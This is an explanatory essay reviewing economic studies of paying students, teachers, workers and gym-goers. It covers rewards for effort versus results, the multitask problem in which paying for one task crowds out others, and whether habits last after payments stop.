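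With an input reward, the student doesn't need to know how effort affects her test result, but the payer does. He has to choose an activity that improves the result, check that she did it and set a sensible price. If he chooses badly, he gets more of the activity and no better result.

### Paying pupils in Dallas, New York and Chicago

Fryer tested both kinds of reward in the 2007–08 and 2008–09 school years, in 203 schools with about 27,000 students. He ran a separate trial in each city and randomly chose about half of the participating schools to offer payments.

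In Dallas, second graders chose their own books and earned $2 for each one they read, after passing a short computer quiz on it. In New York, fourth and seventh graders earned money according to their scores on ten tests during the year. In Chicago, ninth graders earned money every five weeks for their grades in five courses, but would receive half of it only if they finished high school.

Fryer then compared scores on other achievement tests, for which nobody was paid. The table gives the effects from the 2011 journal version of *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* in standard deviations (σ), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1σ would move a pupil from ahead of 50 percent of pupils to ahead of 54 percent.

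| City and grade | What earned money | Average earned | Effect on reading | Effect on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, second | $2 a book | $14 | 0.012σ | 0.079σ |
| New York, fourth | Up to $25 a test | $139 | −0.026σ | 0.062σ |
| New York, seventh | Up to $50 a test | $232 | 0.004σ | −0.031σ |
| Chicago, ninth | Up to $50 a course grade | $696 | −0.006σ | −0.010σ |

None of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet in the 2010 working paper, Fryer concluded that rewarding inputs raises achievement and rewarding outputs doesn't. That paper also covered a programme in Washington that he classed as an input trial, and he estimated the reading gain in Dallas at 0.18σ to 0.25σ.

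The 2011 article reports only one statistically significant gain, among English-speaking pupils in Dallas. Pupils in regular classes took a reading test in English and scored 0.173σ higher if their school offered payments. Pupils in bilingual classes took a different test in Spanish and scored 0.118σ lower, though this difference could be due to chance. The lower end of the 2010 estimate is close to the 2011 estimate for the English test alone, so averaging in the Spanish test probably explains most of the change.

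Pupils in the bilingual classes read 15.3 books on average, against 9.9 for the others, so a lack of reading doesn't explain their scores. But on average 6.4 of their books were in English. Fryer suspects that reading in English set back the weakest pupils, who were still struggling with written Spanish, although he had no definitive test of this. If he is right, the programme rewarded an activity that helped one group and harmed another.

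The trials also had limited statistical power. Fryer designed them to detect effects of 0.15σ or more, but the payments were low enough that much smaller gains would have been worthwhile. He calculated that a gain of 0.0006σ in Dallas, or of 0.004σ to 0.016σ in New York and Chicago, would have given a 5 percent return. Given his standard errors, the true gain in reading could have been as large as about 0.15σ in Dallas and about 0.05σ in New York and Chicago. So none of the trials rules out a worthwhile gain, though any gain in reading from the output rewards was probably small.

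Comparing the cities is a weak test of whether it is better to reward inputs or outputs, because the pupils differed in age and the Dallas schools also introduced reading-quiz software, which may have had its own effect. Faster payment can't explain the better result in Dallas, because pupils there received their money only three times a year, while Fryer's team paid pupils in the other cities within days of verifying the results. But the Dallas pupils found out straight after each book whether they had earned the $2.

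### Why paying for scores did so little

In New York, the payments did not raise scores even on the tests students were paid for. On the last paid maths test, seventh graders in the paid schools scored 0.115σ lower than those in the other schools, a statistically significant difference.

The pupils cared about the money. Fryer had seven full-time researchers observe twelve students and their families, along with ten classrooms. When pupils at one school were asked to propose a new school "law", they voted almost unanimously for taking paid tests every day. But the researchers also asked pupils after each test how they could earn more next time, and the pupils talked about reading the questions more carefully or not racing to finish. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. These pupils didn't seem to know how to do well at school, a different problem from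 that of the Dominican boys in Jensen's study, who didn't know what school was worth.

Twelve students are too few to settle the matter, and Fryer gives three other possible explanations:

- Pupils may know what to do but lack the self-control to study today for a test five weeks away.
- They may need better teaching or more help from parents before extra effort can raise their scores.
- They may think, perhaps correctly, that luck largely determines their scores.

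He could test only the explanation about teaching, and only roughly. In fourth-grade maths, pupils with better teachers gained more from the payments, but in seventh-grade maths the pattern reversed.

Chicago's payments produced a modest rise of 0.093σ in the grades they rewarded, and students passed about half a course more. Both gains were borderline significant. Students made no gain on the later achievement test, but Fryer notes that it had little to do with what they learned in class and took place about four months after the payments ended.

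### A direct comparison in Indian classrooms

Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?*, tested both kinds of reward in the same classrooms. She describes the study as the first randomized experiment to compare an input reward, an output reward and no reward for students in one setting. It covered 45 classes of fourth to sixth graders in Mumbai and Pune, who learned part of their maths on tablets.

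Every class had the same practice modules and tests, in two units of about six weeks each. To complete a module, a pupil had to answer eight of the last ten questions correctly on the first try, then answer five more. After a mistake, the software showed a worked solution, and pupils could also watch a video.

Hirshleifer randomly assigned each class to one of three groups. Pupils in the input group earned 20 points for each correct answer that counted in the modules. Those in the output group earned 125 points for each correct answer on a 16-question test at the end of the unit. The comparison group earned nothing. Pupils in both paid groups could earn about 2,000 points a unit, worth 200 rupees, and spend them in an online store on items from erasers to chess sets.

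Two or three days after the first test, all the classes took a second test on the same material, and nobody earned points for it. The table shows how much better each paid group did than the comparison group.

| Measure | Pupils rewarded for practice | Pupils rewarded for test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the practice modules | 0.52σ | 0.01σ |
| First test, which earned points only for the output group | 0.52σ | 0.37σ |
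| Second test, which earned nobody points | 0.58σ | 0.24σ |

The input group's gain of 0.58σ would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 72 percent of pupils. The output group's gain of 0.24σ was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. The exception was the version Hirshleifer specified in advance, where the gains were 0.66σ for the input group and 0.35σ for the output group. Both were significant, so test rewards may have helped too. But in both sets of estimates, the input reward did about 0.3σ better than the output reward, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

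The input reward also cost less per unit of learning. Raising scores by 0.1σ took about $0.32 in rewards per pupil with the input reward and about $0.60 with the output reward. The second figure is uncertain because it depends on an imprecise estimate for the output-reward group.

Pupils rewarded for practice finished about one module more than the comparison group, which averaged 3.3 out of 8. They also needed fewer questions to complete each module and didn't spend significantly longer practising. Hirshleifer concludes that they mostly concentrated harder. Pupils rewarded for test answers did no more practice than pupils who earned nothing, even though practice would have earned them more points on the test.

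Without the second, unrewarded test, Hirshleifer couldn't have told whether pupils in the output group had learned more or had only tried harder on the day or cheated. The Chicago experiments by Levitt and colleagues had shown that a reward can raise test scores even when pupils have no time to learn anything. In India, the output group's advantage was smaller on the unrewarded test than on the rewarded one. Extra effort on the day would produce this pattern, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

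The questions on the second test came from the same pool as the practice modules, so its results show that pupils learned the topics they had practised. That is easier to achieve than a gain on a broad state test, which may be one reason the effects are so much larger than Fryer's. About a quarter of pupils missed the second test, often because teachers thought them too far behind for grade-level work. The three groups missed it at similar rates, but we can learn little about the weakest pupils from the results.

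### How much of the difference is present bias?

Before the trial, Hirshleifer had pupils choose between smaller amounts sooner and larger amounts later, to spend on things like crayons and sweets. About 16 percent of those who gave consistent answers were present-biased. The input reward raised these pupils' scores by about 0.83σ, which was 0.28σ more than it raised other pupils' scores. The output reward did not raise their scores significantly more than other pupils' scores.

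This matches the theory, but Hirshleifer treats the analysis as exploratory, and the input reward also raised scores by about 0.55σ among pupils who showed no present bias. Few pupils were present-biased, so their extra response adds only about 0.04σ to the average gain. Most of the input reward's advantage must therefore come from something other than present bias, unless the measure missed many present-biased pupils.

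Pupils in both groups waited two to three weeks for the items they bought, but those in the input group saw their points rise as they answered, which may have been enough of a reward to keep them going.

If pupils didn't know that practice would help, being rewarded for it might have taught them. Hirshleifer could test this because half of the paid classes switched to the other kind of reward for the second unit. Pupils who moved from practice rewards to test rewards did not do clearly better than those who had test rewards both times. The pupils who switched may not have noticed why their scores had improved, particularly as their classmates' scores had improved too.

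### Goals for tasks and goals for grades

In *Using Goals to Motivate College Students*, Clark, Gill and colleagues (2018) tested a similar distinction, without paying anyone, on almost 4,000 students taking an introductory economics course at a large American public university. In one experiment, they asked a random half of the students to set goals for their grade or exam scores. In the other, they asked a random half to set goals for how many of the 15 online practice exams they would complete.

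Students who set practice goals completed about 0.5 more practice exams than the comparison group, which averaged 8.6. Their course marks rose by 0.068σ, which was borderline significant. Goals for grades raised marks by 0.028σ, which could easily be chance. The researchers warn against comparing the two experiments directly, and the difference between these effects is smaller than its margin of error. The stronger finding is that practice goals led students to practise more.

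Men who set practice goals did about 0.9 more practice exams and raised their marks by 0.159σ, while women's marks didn't change. Without goals, women did more practice exams than men, 9.2 against 7.9. Men may have more trouble with self-control, as some other studies suggest.

Clark and colleagues explain the results with a model of a present-biased student who dislikes falling short of a goal, so a goal works as a mild commitment device. Students can control whether they complete a practice exam, but their grade comes later and depends partly on luck. Overconfident students may also underestimate how much work it takes to get the grade they want.

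### When a reward for grades lowers them

*Performance Incentives in Education* (Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström, 2025) reports an experiment that offered economics students at Lund University in Sweden large sums for reaching a grade in a seven-week course. The researchers randomly assigned 425 students to four groups. The first could earn 2,000 kronor (about $220) for a C or better, the second could earn 4,000 kronor for an A, the third chose between the two offers, and the fourth received no offer.

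Students with an offer scored 0.20σ lower on average than those without one. Students assigned the A target did worst, scoring 0.30σ lower. Those who chose their own target scored 0.17σ lower, which was borderline significant, so choosing a target may have reduced the harm but did not clearly remove it. The effect did not last into later courses.

The harm was greatest when the target did not suit the student. Weaker students assigned the A target scored 0.38σ lower than similar students without an offer. At the start, students put their chance of an A at 45 percent on average if they were offered money for one, but only 5 percent of those who took the exam got one. The offer had persuaded many students to aim for an A, and the researchers suspect that they lost heart or panicked when it moved out of reach. Students' exam scores fell, but their reported motivation and homework marks did not.

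The estimates are smaller and less certain when the researchers adjust for fewer student characteristics. The offers were all-or-nothing, so a student who just missed the grade earned nothing. The trial is better evidence against targets like these than against output rewards in general.

The wider evidence from universities is more favourable. *Effects of performance-based financial incentives on higher education students* (Lintner, 2024) pooled 18 randomized trials with 20,286 students. Rewards for performance increased the number of credits students earned and slightly improved their average grades. They also raised exam scores when they targeted a single subject. Larger rewards worked no better than smaller ones. Lintner recommends small rewards that many students can earn over large ones that only a few can.

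Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that, in this kind of research, some of the gain in credits and grades may come from students choosing easier courses. Course choice can't explain higher exam scores in a single subject, though, so the trials as a whole suggest that paying for results can help university students a little.

### Who should get which reward?

The Indian trial suited input rewards unusually well because the pupils were young, the curriculum already contained a useful activity and the tablets recorded every answer at almost no extra cost. A payer without those advantages may reward the wrong activity or spend more on checking it than the reward is worth.

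To earn the input rewards, pupils in Dallas had to pass a quiz on each book, and pupils in India had to answer questions correctly. Hirshleifer acknowledges that mastering a module could count as an intermediate output. She decided against paying for time on the tablet because pupils could log in and do something else, and they often did use the tablets for games. These trials therefore support rewarding small, checkable pieces of work that the person can complete with effort, rather than hours spent.

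Studies of workers support that caution. Hirshleifer notes that earlier research found workers produce less on hourly wages, which reward time, than when they are paid for each unit of output. Experienced workers also know how to produce more, which the New York pupils did not. The two kinds of reward can be closer when adults do complex work. In a trial with health workers by Mohanan and colleagues, which Hirshleifer cites, input and output rewards were equally effective, but the input reward was much more cost-effective.

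Output rewards can work for schoolchildren too. Fryer describes a programme in Kenya that offered scholarships to sixth-grade girls who scored in the top 15 percent of their district. Test scores rose by 0.19σ among girls and by 0.08σ among boys, who were not eligible. The pupils evidently found some way to improve, though their teachers may have helped.

A payer who can't identify a useful activity can also reward results and help people achieve them. Clark and colleagues cite a trial by Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos at a Canadian university. Scholarships for good grades raised first-year grades by 0.01σ on their own and by 0.23σ when combined with mentoring. By the second year, the combined program's gain had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.08σ.

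## What happens to investment that nobody measures?

Rewarding one kind of investment can reduce others that the payer doesn't measure, because they all draw on the same person's time and attention. Economists call this the multitask problem. In a Houston trial, payments for maths practice lowered pupils' reading scores. But in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, bonuses for teachers raised scores even in subjects the bonuses didn't cover. The effect on unpaid work depends on whether it competes with the paid work or benefits from it.

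### One worker and two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, a factory worker uses the firm's machine and is paid per piece. Looking after the machine is an investment, since it takes time now and brings benefits later, but it earns the worker nothing. They also discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

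In the model, an employer can't observe effort, only a noisy measure of its result, such as a test score. He pays a salary plus a rate for each unit of that measure. The worker dislikes risk, so he has to compensate her for pay that varies with luck. She also has several tasks, and effort on one can make effort on another harder.

Fryer, Devi and Holden (2012), in *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, who ran the Houston trial, write the cost of effort on two tasks as:

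Cost = ½(c₁e₁² + c₂e₂²) + ke₁e₂

Each e is the effort on one task, each c determines how quickly that task becomes tiring, and k measures how much the tasks get in each other's way. Let b₁ and b₂ be what a unit of effort on each task brings the worker, in pay or in satisfaction. She adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings:

b₁ = c₁e₁ + ke₂

b₂ = c₂e₂ + ke₁

Solving these two equations gives her effort on each task:

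e₁ = (b₁c₂ − kb₂) / (c₁c₂ − k²)

e₂ = (b₂c₁ − kb₁) / (c₁c₂ − k²)

A higher reward for task one (b₁) lowers effort on task two (e₂) if k is positive. If k is negative, the tasks help each other, and raising the reward increases effort on both. For example, let c₁ and c₂ both be 1, and suppose a unit of effort on either task gives the worker 6 in satisfaction. The employer then adds a bonus for task one, the only task he can measure.

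| Bonus per unit of task one | Tasks compete (k = 0.5): task one | Tasks compete: task two | Tasks help each other (k = −0.5): task one | Tasks help each other: task two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 16 |

When the tasks compete, a bonus of 6 triples effort on the measured task and ends all work on the other.

Present bias makes unmeasured investment easier to displace. Suppose the 6 that task two brings is a later return of 12, which the worker counts at half because her β is 0.5. A patient worker would count the full 12 and would abandon task two only if the bonus on task one reached 18.

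### When the best bonus is none

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out the best rate of pay for task one when the employer can't measure task two at all. If v₁ and v₂ are what a unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer, the rate that leaves the two sides best off between them is:

Best rate = (v₁ − v₂k/c₂) / (1 + rs²(c₁ − k²/c₂))

Here r is the worker's dislike of risk and s² is the noise in the measure. Take the competing tasks from the table, and suppose the measure is exact, so s² is 0, and effort on task one is worth 4. If task two is worth nothing, the best bonus is 4, the full value of the work. It falls to 3 if task two is worth 2, and to zero if task two is worth 8. If task two is worth more than 8, the employer would do better to discourage task one, even though he values it. Noise lowers the bonus further, so with rs² at 1, the bonus of 3 becomes about 1.7.

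In a more extreme case, a homeowner wants her contractor to work carefully, which she can't measure, and to finish on time, which she can. An hour spent on either goal tires him equally, so any bonus for punctuality would lead him to spend all his hours on that. If work done without care is worthless to her, the best contract is a fixed price, even if she can measure punctuality perfectly and he doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor will work some hours without a bonus. He then doesn't mind how he divides those hours, so he follows her instructions.

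They offer this as one reason why so many jobs pay a fixed salary, even where the employer can measure part of the work well. The argument depends on workers being somewhat willing to do the unmeasured task for its own sake. Someone who gets nothing from it, now or later, won't do it under a fixed salary either.

### Quantity against quality in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of the model on 126 factory workers in China, with more than 2,200 observations. The researchers added a bonus for each piece produced and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. The managers saw only quantity.

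Workers who normally earned a flat wage produced far more with the bonus, but the quality of their work fell sharply. For workers already paid per piece, the bonus raised quantity a little and left quality unchanged. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report that workers gave up quality for quantity, but that the effect was statistically significant only among those on a flat wage.

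The difference fits the model, because a bonus changes the balance between tasks most for people who previously had no reason to favour quantity. But the piece-rate workers may have been neglecting quality before the bonus began, so the result doesn't show that their usual pay was harmless.

### Paying for maths in Houston

In the 2010–11 school year, Fryer and colleagues paid fifth graders in 25 low-performing Houston schools $2 for each maths objective they mastered, and compared them with pupils in 25 similar schools chosen at random. Each objective was a single skill in the Accelerated Math program, which both groups of schools received. To master one, pupils practised on worksheets and then answered at least four of five test questions correctly. Parents also earned $2 per objective, plus $20 for each of up to eight meetings with the teacher. Teachers earned $6 a meeting, on top of the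 district's bonuses for test scores. The average pupil earned about $227.

Pupils in the paid schools mastered about 125 percent more objectives than the others, a difference of 1.087 standard deviations. When the researchers raised the payment to $6 for one week without warning, pupils went from mastering a little over two objectives a week to nearly six.

Scores on the state maths test, which didn't earn pupils anything, rose by only 0.081σ. Reading scores fell by 0.084σ, or by 0.077σ after adjusting for more pupil characteristics. The maths gain came almost entirely from three of the test's six sections, where scores rose by 0.137σ. Only 105 of the program's 152 objectives matched the state curriculum, and 91 of those fell within these three sections.

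Parents in the paid schools also favoured maths at home. They were 12 percentage points more likely to say they asked more about maths than about reading. In an earlier draft, Fryer, Devi and Holden (2016) report that the fall in reading came mainly from schools where different teachers taught the two subjects, so a single teacher moving lesson time from reading to maths can't fully explain it.

That draft puts the fall on the state reading test at 0.039σ, which could be due to chance. But it also reports significant falls on a separate national test in reading (0.044σ), science (0.085σ) and social studies (0.055σ). Together, these results are stronger evidence that unpaid subjects suffered than either reading result alone.

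### Why did the weakest pupils lose most?

The averages don't show a large difference between pupils who had done well in maths before the trial and those who had done badly. The table compares pupils in the paid schools with similar pupils in the other schools.

| Earlier maths score | Extra objectives mastered | Maths, paid year | Reading, paid year | Maths, a year after pay ended | Reading, a year after pay ended |
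|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 1.66σ | +0.228σ | +0.023σ | +0.134σ | +0.103σ |
| Bottom fifth | 0.686σ | −0.004σ | −0.165σ | −0.223σ | −0.170σ |

The strongest pupils gained in maths and lost nothing in reading. The weakest also did more maths, but their maths scores didn't improve and their reading got worse. A year after the payments stopped, the weakest pupils were behind in both subjects. After two years, according to the 2016 draft, they had no clear deficit in maths but were still 0.135σ behind in the unpaid subjects.

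Competition for time can explain the loss in reading during the paid year, but not why maths fell after the payments ended. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the weakest pupils learned that they were less able than they had thought. In their version of the model, neither the payer nor the pupil knows how much the pupil's effort will achieve. Without a reward, a pupil makes little effort, so she learns little about her ability. If a reward gets her to work hard and her result is still poor, she concludes that effort brings her less than she had hoped, and she tries less the next year. If pupils believe that ability in one subject goes with ability in another, disappointment in maths also lowers their effort in reading.

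To check this, the researchers looked at pupils in the paid schools whose maths scores were well above or below what their number of mastered objectives predicted. The following year, pupils who had scored well below the prediction did 0.252σ worse in maths than those who had scored as predicted, and pupils who had scored well above it did 0.498σ better.

This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers couldn't assign good and bad surprises at random, so a pupil who scored lower than predicted may have had some other difficulty that also affected the next year. They also acknowledge that pupils may have learned that mastering objectives doesn't raise test scores much, rather than anything about themselves. Loss of interest is a less likely cause, because pupils in the paid schools reported enjoying maths and schoolwork about as much as the others did.

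If pupils already do too little schoolwork, overestimating their ability may help them, so learning their true ability can leave them worse off.

Because the trial paid pupils, parents and teachers at once, the researchers can't tell whose behaviour caused the losses. They also hadn't planned to test whether gains in one subject would come at the expense of another. In the 2016 draft, when they allowed for similarities among pupils in the same school, the average effects on test scores were no longer statistically significant, though the contrast between strong and weak pupils held up better.

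### Paying for several things in Washington

The same researchers had earlier tried a broader reward in Washington, D.C., in the programme that Fryer classed as an input trial. From 2008 to 2010, 17 of 34 participating schools, chosen at random, paid sixth to eighth graders for five things. All 17 paid for attendance and behaviour, and in the second year they also paid for regular short tests. Each school chose the rest, such as homework or wearing a uniform. Pupils could earn up to $1,500 a year, paid every two weeks. On average they earned $533 in the first year and $698 in the second.

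Maths scores rose by 0.139σ a year and reading scores by 0.146σ. Pupils were 28 percent less likely to commit a behavioural offence and more likely to report finishing their homework. The weakest fifth gained 0.208σ across the two subjects and the strongest fifth 0.079σ, the reverse of the Houston pattern.

Fryer and colleagues conclude that a payer should reward several inputs, because pupils treat school subjects as competing for their effort. The comparison also fits a simpler explanation. Coming to class on time and behaving well help a pupil in every subject, while mastering a maths objective helps mainly in maths. If so, rewarding attendance alone might also have avoided the Houston losses.

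Pupils in Washington didn't report working harder in general, which suggests that their effort rose only where it earned money. The comparison between the cities is also weak, because Washington's pupils were older and could earn three times as much, and its schools chose some of the rewards. After the researchers allowed for similarities within schools, the first year's gains were still statistically significant, but the average gain over both years was just short of significance.

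### Bonuses for teachers

Holmstrom and Milgrom worried about paying teachers for test scores. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) tested it in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on her own pupils' improvement in maths and in Telugu, the local language. In another 100, all the teachers shared a bonus based on the school's improvement, and the remaining 100 schools had no bonuses. A teacher earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of average improvement above 5, so an improvement of 15 points was worth 5,000 rupees, about half a month's pay.

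After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27σ higher in maths and 0.17σ higher in Telugu. Teachers earned no bonus for science and social studies, but scores rose there too, by 0.11σ and 0.18σ. These gains came from pupils' progress in the paid subjects, especially language, evidently because a child who reads better can learn more from a social studies textbook. Once the researchers accounted for progress in the paid subjects, attending a bonus school brought no further advantage in science or social studies.

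The researchers designed the bonus to make narrow teaching unprofitable. It depended on the average score of all pupils, so a teacher couldn't earn more by concentrating on those near a pass mark. Pupils who missed the final test still counted, with a low score. Outside staff ran the tests, which included textbook exercises and questions that required the same skills in an unfamiliar form. Pupils in the bonus schools gained on both kinds of question. The researchers found two cases of cheating in the second year and excluded those schools.

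After two years, individual bonuses had raised scores by 0.28σ and shared bonuses by 0.15σ. Other schools in the project received an extra teacher or a grant for materials, which cost about as much or more, and their pupils gained only 0.09σ.

Teachers in Andhra Pradesh had time to spare. A national survey had found a quarter of Indian primary teachers absent on a given day, and fewer than half teaching. The bonuses didn't improve attendance, but 16 percent of teachers in the bonus schools said they had held extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5 percent in the other schools. Teachers in the bonus schools were also twice as likely to have given practice tests. So at least some of the extra work in maths and language came out of teachers' free time, not out of time for other subjects.

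*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, by Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, tested two kinds of bonus in 180 Tanzanian schools. One paid teachers for each skill their pupils mastered, and the other paid them according to how their pupils ranked against others who had started at a similar level. After two years, scores on the test that determined the bonus had risen by 0.22σ under the first scheme and 0.13σ under the second. On a similar test with no money attached, the gains were 0.095σ and 0.041σ, and the second could be due to chance. The researchers think pupils probably tried harder on the test that determined the bonus. They found no sign that science, which earned teachers nothing, had suffered.

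A wider set of studies is less reassuring. *The Impact of Teacher Performance Pay Programs on Student Academic Achievement*, a meta-analysis presented at a conference in April 2026, pooled 356 estimates from 37 studies. On average, teacher bonuses raised maths scores by 0.222 standard deviations and lowered language scores by 0.327. Programmes tended to raise achievement outside the United States and lower it within the country.

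The fall in language is what the multitask model predicts if teachers moved their effort into maths. But that explanation applies only to programmes that rewarded maths more than language, and an average over all programmes can't separate these from ones that rewarded both, such as the one in Andhra Pradesh. The fall is also about four times as large as the one in Houston, so it needs to be confirmed by trials that randomly vary which subjects earn money.

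### When do tasks compete, and when do they help?

Whether paying for one task reduces effort on another depends partly on how much spare time people have. In the two-task model, extra effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, but someone who has been doing very little of either has plenty of room to do more. Muralidharan and Sundararaman make this point about teachers, and it may explain why bonuses have done better outside the United States. A teacher or pupil whose day is already full has to take time for the rewarded task from something else.

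It also matters whether the paid task builds a skill that the unpaid one needs. Language skills helped with social studies in Andhra Pradesh, but paying for maths objectives in Houston did little even for the parts of the maths test that the objectives didn't cover. A payer who can afford to reward only one thing should therefore choose something that other investments depend on.

A third condition is how closely the measure matches what the payer wants. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that rewarding scores does less harm where preparing for exams is close to good teaching, as they think it may be in India. If drilling raises scores but teaches little, the same bonus encourages teachers to drill at the expense of learning.

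The effect on unpaid tasks also varies between people. In Houston, the same payment did not lower the strongest pupils' reading scores, but it lowered the weakest pupils' scores by 0.165σ. The average effect can therefore be small even when one group loses a lot.

If the tasks compete, the payer can reduce the bonus, reward more of the tasks or divide the tasks between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong performance pay, and the others to a second worker on a steadier wage. This works only if the tasks can be separated. One worker can run a machine while another maintains it, but a pupil can't hand her reading to someone else.

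The employer can also let the worker own the thing that needs investment. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where a franchise owner keeps at least 90 percent of sales, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. The franchise owner can have strong rewards for today's sales because she also bears the loss if she neglects the restaurant. But that loss comes later, so ownership protects unmeasured investment less well when the owner is present-biased.

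## Do habits last after payments stop?

Some habits last after payments stop, but usually only for weeks or months. In most trials that paid people to exercise, the extra activity faded soon after the money stopped. The longest-lasting gain came from a trial that followed the payments with an optional commitment contract. Gym trials have found little sign that payment leaves people exercising less than they would have without it, but a reward for school attendance in India seems to have harmed the pupils who most needed help.

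### Two opposed predictions

Habit formation means that past activity makes present activity easier or more enjoyable. If exercise is habit-forming, someone who is paid to go to the gym for two months may keep going after the payments stop. Crowding out means that payment weakens a person's own wish to do something. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argued in 1985 that putting a price on an enjoyable task can make it less enjoyable. As *A systematic review of financial incentives given in the healthcare setting* points out, people paid to exercise might then exercise less after the payments stop than they did before the payments began.

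Carrera, Royer and colleagues, in *The Structure of Health Incentives*, add habits to the model of present bias. In its simplest form, a person acts today if:

βb − c + h + p > 0

Here b is the later benefit, c is today's cost, p is today's payment and h is the strength of the habit, which grows on days when she acts and shrinks on days when she doesn't. In the 10-and-15 example with β at 0.5, the sum without a habit or a payment is −2.5, so a payment of 3 gets her to act. If each day of effort adds 0.5 to h, then after six days h is 3 and the sum without payment is 0.5, so she keeps acting without payment. But if h can't exceed 2, the sum without payment is never above −0.5, and she stops when the payments stop.

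In practice, acting is harder on some days than others. A habit makes her more likely to act, but on a hard day she still stays at home, which weakens the habit. Unless the habit is strong compared with these swings in difficulty, her activity drifts back to its old level.

Crowding out acts like a negative h. Before the payments, this person exercised whenever the cost was below 7.5. If being paid reduces her enjoyment by 1 unit, then after the payments stop she exercises only when the cost is below 6.5. Both effects can occur at once, so a trial that compares people whose payments have ended with people who were never paid measures only the net result.

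### From students to employees

In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid university students to attend a gym a number of times during one month. In both their studies, paid students went more often after the payments ended than students in the comparison groups. The entire gain came from people who had not been regular gym-goers.

In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) ran a similar trial and also asked students to predict their later attendance. The students greatly overestimated it, which suggests that they were at least partly naive about their present bias. Attendance rose after the payments, and the researchers found no crowding out. But an earlier version (Acland and Levy, 2013) reports that the habit decayed substantially over the break between semesters. *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation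 in Gym Attendance”*, published later in the same journal, reports that even the initial habit result rested on misreported estimates and that the correct ones do not confirm it.

In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) ran a workplace version of the test, with 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company that had its own gym. For four weeks, a randomly chosen group was offered $10 a visit for up to three visits a week, plus free membership and $20 for joining. The share who went at least once a week roughly doubled, from about 20 percent to about 40 percent. At least 70 percent of the increase was new exercise rather than exercise moved from elsewhere.

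Over the next two months, people who had received only the payments kept about 17 percent of that gain. Those who already belonged to the gym were back at the comparison group's level by the third month. They did not fall below it, as they might have if the payments had crowded out the enthusiasm they already had.

People who had not been gym members did better, keeping about a quarter of their gain for the rest of the year. This may not be a habit in the usual sense. Joining took some effort, including an hour-long assessment, and the payments may simply have stopped people from putting it off.

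The table compares the trials, using figures mainly from Royer and colleagues. The last row is a later trial with new members of a commercial gym.

| Who received payments | Extra visits a week during payment | Extra visits a week afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2009 study | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| Students, later study (disputed) | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Employees, payments only | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| New gym members | 0.14 | None |

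Even a weak lasting effect can matter to a payer. The employees each made about 2.2 extra visits during the four paid weeks, then about one more over the following nine weeks (0.11 a week) at no further cost.

### Why new gym members barely responded

*Can financial incentives help people trying to establish new habits?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018) tested rewards on 690 new gym members, who might be expected to benefit most because they were already trying to build a habit. Three groups could each earn a different reward for nine visits in their first six weeks: a $30 gift card, a $60 gift card, or an item worth about $30 that they had chosen in advance. A comparison group received $30 however often they went.

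The rewards added only 0.14 visits a week during those six weeks and nothing afterwards. Doubling the gift card from $30 to $60 made little difference. New members planned to go three times a week, but without a reward they went about twice in the first week and about once a week by the end of the second month. On average they put their chance of reaching the nine-visit target at 78 percent. Someone that confident has little reason to make an extra trip to secure the reward, and may notice they are falling behind only when the target is out of reach.

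This trial provides little evidence about whether habits last, because the rewards hardly changed what people did. It is better evidence against paying overconfident people for reaching a distant target.

The researchers ran a stronger test of their model of habits on 980 employees at the company where Royer and colleagues had run their trial. One group earned $10 a visit for up to two visits a week over eight weeks. They kept up about half of their extra visits in the next eight weeks, but within a few months they were going no more often than the comparison group. Another group could earn the same maximum of $160, but at $25 a visit for two weeks and $5 a visit for the other six. Those payments produced no lasting increase in visits.

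For employees who were not yet members, the researchers also tried paying $10 a visit for only four weeks. Fewer than half as many people joined as with the eight-week offer, but almost as many were still exercising after the payments ended. The longer offer mostly attracted people who came for the money and left when the payments stopped.

### Adding a commitment contract

When the four weeks of payments ended, Royer and colleagues offered about half of the paid employees a commitment contract by email. Anyone who signed chose an amount of money that would go to charity if they went more than 14 days without visiting the gym during the next eight weeks. The other paid employees received a nearly identical email that encouraged them to keep going but didn't mention money.

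Only 12 percent of those offered the contract signed it, staking $58 on average, and 63 percent of the signers kept their promise. Yet over the next two months, the whole group offered the contract kept about 45 percent of its gain in attendance, compared with 17 percent for the group that had only the payments. For the rest of the year, attendance in the group offered the contract was 25 percent above the comparison group's. In the journal version, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) still detected an effect several years later.

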